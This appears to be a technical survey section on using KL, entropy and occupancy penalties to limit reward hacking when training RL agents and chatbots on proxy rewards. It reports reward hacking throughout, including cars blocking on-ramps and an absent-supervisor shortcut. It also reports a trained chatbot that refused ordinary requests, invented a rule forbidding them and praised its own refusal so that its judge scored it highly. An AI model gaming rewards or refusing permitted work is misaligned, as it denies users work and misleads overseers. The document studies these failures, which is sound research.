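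Suppose the state from earlier sections has training rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 for its three actions, but the true reward of the first action is only 0.2. The unregularized optimum always takes that action and earns a true reward of 0.2. With an entropy bonus and τ = 0.5, the policy takes the three actions with probabilities 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075 and earns an average true reward of 0.41. With a very large τ, it chooses uniformly and earns 0.33. Compared with the unregularized optimum, the policy at τ = 0.5 loses 0.149 in training reward but gains 0.21 in true reward, and shrinking τ to zero would remove that gain.

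The benefit of regularization depends on which actions' rewards are misestimated. If the true rewards were 1.0 for the first action and 0 for the second, the unregularized optimum would earn 1.0 and the regularized one only 0.55. However, the highest-ranked actions are the most likely to be overrated. When a designer estimates many rewards with random errors, the action with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly because its reward was overestimated.

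### Reward errors that a penalty insures against

Regularization also gives a guarantee about rewards other than the one used in training. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* describes regularized learning as a game in which the policy chooses actions and an imagined adversary changes the rewards within a limited set. The paper unifies earlier results, including those of Husain and colleagues (2021), who covered any convex regularizer, and Derman and colleagues (2021), who derived the regularizer from a set of possible rewards.

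For a KL penalty in a single state, the equivalence is

Σₐ p(a) r(a) − τ KL(p ‖ p_ref) = minimum over Δ of Σₐ p(a) ( r(a) − Δ(a) )

where the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σₐ p_ref(a) exp( Δ(a)/τ ) ≤ 1

Δ(a) is how much the adversary lowers the reward of action a, so negative values raise it. The equation follows from the convex conjugate of the penalty. A policy with a regularized value of 0.7 therefore earns at least 0.7 under every allowed change in the rewards.

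In the example, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.5, the worst allowed change cuts the first reward by 0.254 and the second by 0.054, and raises the third by 0.746. All three actions are then worth 0.746, so no other policy could do better under the changed rewards. The policy's regularized value is also 0.746.

An entropy bonus leads to the same policy in this state, but it includes a constant that raises the regularized value to 1.296. A guarantee of this higher value holds only for changes that raise every reward, so it doesn't cover the unchanged training reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* uses this difference to explain why an earlier analysis by Eysenbach and Levine seemed to show that entropy regularization was not robust even to the original reward.

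Under the KL condition, no action's reward can fall by as much as τ log(1/p_ref(a)), which is 0.55 here. The error of 0.8 in the opening example exceeds this limit, so the guarantee does not apply. The policy's true reward of 0.41 is well below 0.746, though still better than the unregularized policy's. Smaller cuts satisfy the condition only if other rewards rise enough to compensate. For example, a cut of 0.4 to the first reward requires the other two to rise by about 0.47 each.

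The limit is higher for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but it grows slowly. At τ = 0.1, it is 1.4 for an answer with a reference probability of one in a million and 2.1 for one in a billion. If the reward overrates such an answer by 10, the penalty provides no guarantee.

When there are many states, the guarantee holds if the condition is met in every state. The condition is not met if the reward overrates every action in some state by the same amount, as when a faulty sensor reports a successful delivery whenever the robot stands in a certain corner. The penalty may still discourage unusual choices on the way to that corner, but once there, the robot can follow the reference policy and incur no further penalty.

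### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied reward errors in language model training. They used one reward model in place of the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on data it had labelled. As policies trained on the proxies moved further from their starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, but beyond some distance the reward from the first model fell.

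In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine when a KL penalty can prevent such a decline. They write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the utility people want and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If X is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, very large errors are common enough that a new policy can produce them more often with almost no increase in KL divergence.

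For example, suppose the training reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes on either side of t. The table shows the new policy's KL divergence from the reference, alongside a light-tailed case in which the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ under the reference.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
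|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row with the heavy tail, and by about 10 with the light tail. With the heavy tail, the penalty for this gain shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the gain outweighs the penalty for large enough t, even if the coefficient β is large. Replacing 10/t with 1,000/t would produce a gain a hundred times as large, and its penalty would also shrink towards zero as t grows.

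In the last row, the new policy behaves like the reference 99.99% of the time. If the extreme rewards come from errors and utility is light-tailed, the new policy's average utility is almost the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the error is heavy-tailed and utility is not, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference and no gain in utility. The proof also covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

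The paper proves the opposite for utility and error that are light-tailed and independent, when utility has no upper limit: average utility grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean 0 under the reference policy, and utility has a standard deviation of 1. The penalized optimum then has an average utility of 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1. A larger error raises the training reward further but doesn't change this result, because the policy can increase utility and error separately.

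It is a strong assumption that the error is independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. If its standard deviation in that range is 2, the highest training rewards come almost entirely from outcomes in that range with large positive errors. As the reward threshold for selecting outcomes rises, the average utility of the selected outcomes stays below 1, even though utility and error are both light-tailed.

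To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the chat model's texts are closer to what a policy would write.

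They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score unusually highly. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, too little to be worthwhile under an ordinary penalty. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the reward rather than the error itself.

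Light-tailed error does not explain the decline in performance that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility depend on each other, because texts that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike. Better searches might also find heavy-tailed error in the open models, or the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had it.

The theorem on heavy tails shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. A bounded reward rules out these policies, but bounding can introduce its own errors. For example, if a trading program's profits and losses are clipped to a narrow range, it is penalized no more for a huge loss than for one at the bottom of the range. A bounded reward can still rank a bad answer above a good one.

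### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how well the proxy works under ordinary behaviour, rather than from assumptions about the tail of the error. It calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is some positive r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

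In a traffic simulation, for instance, self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers, and the goal was to keep commutes short. The reward was average speed, a reasonable proxy because speeds are higher when traffic flows well. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so average speed could correlate with short commutes in ordinary driving and still be a bad proxy for the trained cars.

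Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Then

E_π[T] ≥ (1/r) ( E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √χ² )

where E_π is the average over the states and actions that the new policy π visits. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² compares the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference:

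χ² = Σ d_π(s, a)² / d_ref(s, a) − 1

The bound follows from writing the proxy as P = rT + √(1 − r²) W, where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference and is uncorrelated with T. The new policy may raise the proxy by raising W, which contributes nothing to the goal. Because W has standard deviation 1 under the reference, the policy can raise its average by at most √χ². W can therefore account for at most √(1 − r²) √χ² of the improvement in the proxy, and the rest must come from T.

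Suppose r = 0.6 and the new policy raises the proxy by two standard deviations. The true reward is guaranteed to have improved if √χ² is below 2/0.8 = 2.5. If the policy spends half its time on an action that the reference takes 1% of the time, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, √χ² is 4.9 and the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement. The bound also requires that the new policy never do anything that has zero probability under the reference.

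Maximizing the bound is equivalent to maximizing the unscaled proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The coefficient λ is zero for a perfect proxy and 0.8σ for a proxy with r = 0.6. The method does not guarantee an improvement over the reference policy, because the maximum value of the bound may be zero, which the reference policy already achieves.

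### Chi-squared and occupancy penalties

The penalty in this bound compares occupancy measures using chi-squared divergence, whereas the usual penalty for language models compares action probabilities using KL divergence.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose again that the new policy spends half its time on an action that the reference takes 1% of the time. If the reference took the action only once in 10,000 times, √χ² would rise from 4.9 to 50, while KL divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9. A penalty of λ√χ² offsets whatever the policy could gain from any reward error with mean 0 and standard deviation λ under the reference. For an action with a reference probability of one in a million, that includes errors of up to about 1,000λ, whereas a KL penalty with coefficient τ offsets only errors below 13.8τ.

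The second difference matters because small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot moves left or right 100 times. The reference policy moves left half the time and the new policy 60% of the time, so the KL divergence is only 0.02 at each step. But the probability of ending at least 20 steps to the left of the start rises from 3% to 54%. In a simulation of insulin treatment whose proxy reward emphasized the cost of insulin, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to provide a general lower bound on the true reward.

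The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, if the whole answer counts as a single action. They differ when a model acts over several turns, because its earlier actions affect what it encounters later.

Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities because no formula gives them directly. The algorithm, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. ORPO uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio d_π/d_ref, then lowers the reward of each state-action pair in proportion to this ratio. It alternates between training the discriminator and updating the policy.

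Laidlaw and colleagues tested six penalties in five settings: traffic, insulin treatment, a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political downside of lockdowns, a chatbot trained with a small reward model and evaluated by a larger one, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. On the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

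| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Action probabilities, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
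| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five settings. Penalties on action probabilities prevented the worst reward hacking, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations the trained policy was only about as good as the reference policy or slightly worse. Penalties on state-action occupancy improved on the reference policy in every setting where they were tested.

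The evidence that chi-squared divergence works better than KL divergence is more mixed. Chi-squared did better in all four comparisons based on state-action occupancy, but worse in two of the four based on state occupancy. Its advantage of 0.13 on the chatbot task is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The median also doesn't reflect failed runs. With the KL penalty on state occupancy, the traffic scores had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

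The benefit also varied between settings. With the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy, the policy achieved 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose simulation but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The possible improvement is the difference in performance between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

### The worst case over all correlated rewards

The coefficients in that table were the best according to the true reward, which a designer usually cannot measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out this problem and derive a different objective. They consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and maximize the lowest true reward that any of them would give. With P scaled as before, this worst case is

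r E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − E_π[P]² )

The formula connects correlated proxies with the earlier game because it also gives a policy's value against an adversary who picks the reward. Subtracting E_π[P]² under the root accounts for the part of the policy's departure from the reference that raises the proxy. For r = 0.6, a proxy improvement of 2 and χ² = 5, the formula guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.40, compared with 0.35 from the earlier bound. Both bounds become positive under the same condition, so they guarantee improvement over the reference for the same policies, but the new bound is tighter.

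The new objective requires an accurate discriminator. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates, so ORPO's policies still visited states and actions that the reference never did. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case reward.

The new method's policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case rewards are unsurprising, because the method optimizes the worst case directly. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several levels of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulations. In that test, the new method had higher average rewards and less variation than ORPO over a wide range of correlations.

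A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out implausible rewards and makes it possible to see which features a policy is most vulnerable to. But the version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing during training.

Both versions still require choosing r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't use the true reward, but if the actual correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case matters. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour outside the reference policy's experience, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low. Their evaluation left out trajectories that included such behaviour and reported separately how often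 they occurred.

### KL penalties against a language-model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reused the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the judgements of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the true standard and used them to train smaller models as judges, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained chatbots on the smaller judges' scores, using GRPO without a KL penalty by default.

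Training chatbots with judges that gave a score without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking. The chatbots' scores from these judges rose almost to the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and declined later, but no judge prevented the decline.

To test whether regularization would help, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from their largest judge of this kind, which had 14 billion parameters. They compared KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with training without a penalty. All five runs showed similar reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had also found that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement by their standard.

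Heavy tails in the strict sense cannot explain this failure, because the scores were bounded. The judge was accurate on ordinary answers. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b on held-out data was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result fits the account of Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a good proxy fails once training moves the policy away from the behaviour on which the proxy was accurate.

The coefficients may also have been too small to prevent that movement. Because GRPO rescales rewards by their standard deviation, a hack that raises the reward by two standard deviations counts as a gain of 2. At a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(20), or about 500 million. A much stronger penalty might have stopped the hacking, but also useful learning. The sweep used one judge and one chatbot, so it does not show whether a coefficient in between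 would have worked.

Chatbots trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, the model used as the true standard. But gpt-oss-120b was itself a proxy, and training had exploited its errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers and found that the best-scoring Llama model refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that prohibited them, and then praised its own refusal. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it claimed that the rules forbade writing essays. This strategy also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that used another model, GPT-4.1, as its judge.

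### Whether a workable coefficient exists

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether any regularization coefficient is large enough to prevent hacking and small enough to allow improvement by comparing three policies. The safe policy, which also served as the reference, learned in a version of the environment where hacking was impossible. The hacking policy learned from the proxy reward, and the correct policy learned from the true reward.

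Let J be a policy's proxy reward and D its divergence from the safe policy, with subscripts S, H and C for the three policies. The correct policy ranks above the safe one if

λ < (J_C − J_S) / D_C

If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the correct one, the correct policy ranks above it if

λ > (J_H − J_C) / (D_H − D_C)

Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 4 at zero divergence from the reference, the correct policy earns 6 at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy earns 8 at a divergence of 3. The correct policy then has the highest penalized reward for any λ between 1 and 2. If hacking earns 20 instead, λ has to be above 7 for the correct policy to beat hacking but below 2 for it to beat the safe policy, so no coefficient works. When the hacking policy is closer to the reference than the correct policy and also earns more, it has the higher penalized reward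 of the two at every λ.

Opryshko and colleagues applied this test to four small grids. In Box Moving, the task is to push a box upwards, but a button gives an unintended reward of 5. In Absent Supervisor, taking a forbidden shortcut reduces the reward only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato appear watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, the robot should collect diamonds, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10.

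They compared occupancy measures using both √χ² and KL divergence. They also tried two ways of adding randomness to the policies: a softmax, which uses the same exponential formula as an entropy bonus, and ε-greedy choice, which picks a random action 5% of the time. The table shows the share of 10 random seeds in which the correct policy ranked above both others for some positive λ.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
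|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no coefficient worked for any seed, policy type or divergence. Hacking earns a reward of 10 per rock, while a diamond earns only 1, so a penalty large enough to offset the difference can easily outweigh the benefit of collecting more diamonds. The shortcut in Absent Supervisor brings a smaller advantage, which may explain why workable coefficients were more common in that environment. Even when every seed has a workable coefficient, its value may differ between seeds.

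The test ranks already trained policies and does not train new ones with the penalty. Penalized training could produce a fourth policy that is better than the safe one but worse than the correct one. It could also produce a different hack that scores higher than all three, so a positive result in the table does not guarantee success either.

Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the training data instead. For each new step of experience, the program simulates further training with and without that step. It then scores the two resulting policies using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the step if including it would lower the score. Across the four grids and three simulated robots, policies trained this way earned about as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward. Freezing the initial reward estimates did as well in five of the seven tasks, so the filter's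 advantage over freezing comes from the other two.

The filter needs initial data without hacking, but it does not need a safe policy to stay close to. For the grids, that data came from versions where hacking was impossible. If the initial estimates already favour the wrong behaviour, the filter will admit more of it.

### Different settings and reference policies

These results disagree partly because the papers define success differently. Laidlaw and colleagues count a penalty as successful if the policy earns more true reward than the reference. Opryshko and colleagues require the objective to rank the policy trained on the true reward above the alternatives. The pandemic results meet the first standard but are far from the second, because the penalized policies remained much worse than one trained on the true reward.

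Both studies used tomato grids but got opposite results. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty outperformed training on the true reward, while Opryshko and colleagues found a workable coefficient for at most 30% of seeds. The studies used different grids and reference policies, and only Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with the penalty.

The penalty on an improvement depends on the reference policy. If the reference already does most of the task well, a better policy can stay close to it, and a strong penalty does little harm. If the task requires behaviour that the reference rarely shows, the penalty discourages that behaviour just as it would an unfamiliar hack. Divergence from the reference measures only how unusual behaviour is, so it cannot be used to distinguish a new solution from a new way to cheat.

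For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty could prevent reward hacking, with a median true reward of 16.81 compared with 9.16 for training without a penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues found no such protection. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range of penalty coefficients and reported the one that scored best on the reward model standing in for the true reward, while Liu, Yu and colleagues tested only four. The two studies also used different judges, so a penalty strong enough for one proxy may be too weak for another.

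A designer cannot use the proxy reward to choose the regularization coefficient, because a policy that hacks the proxy scores well on it. Scores from a stronger model may not be a safe substitute for the true reward either, since gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to needless refusals. People read more than 100 of those answers and recognized the strategy of refusing needlessly in all of them.
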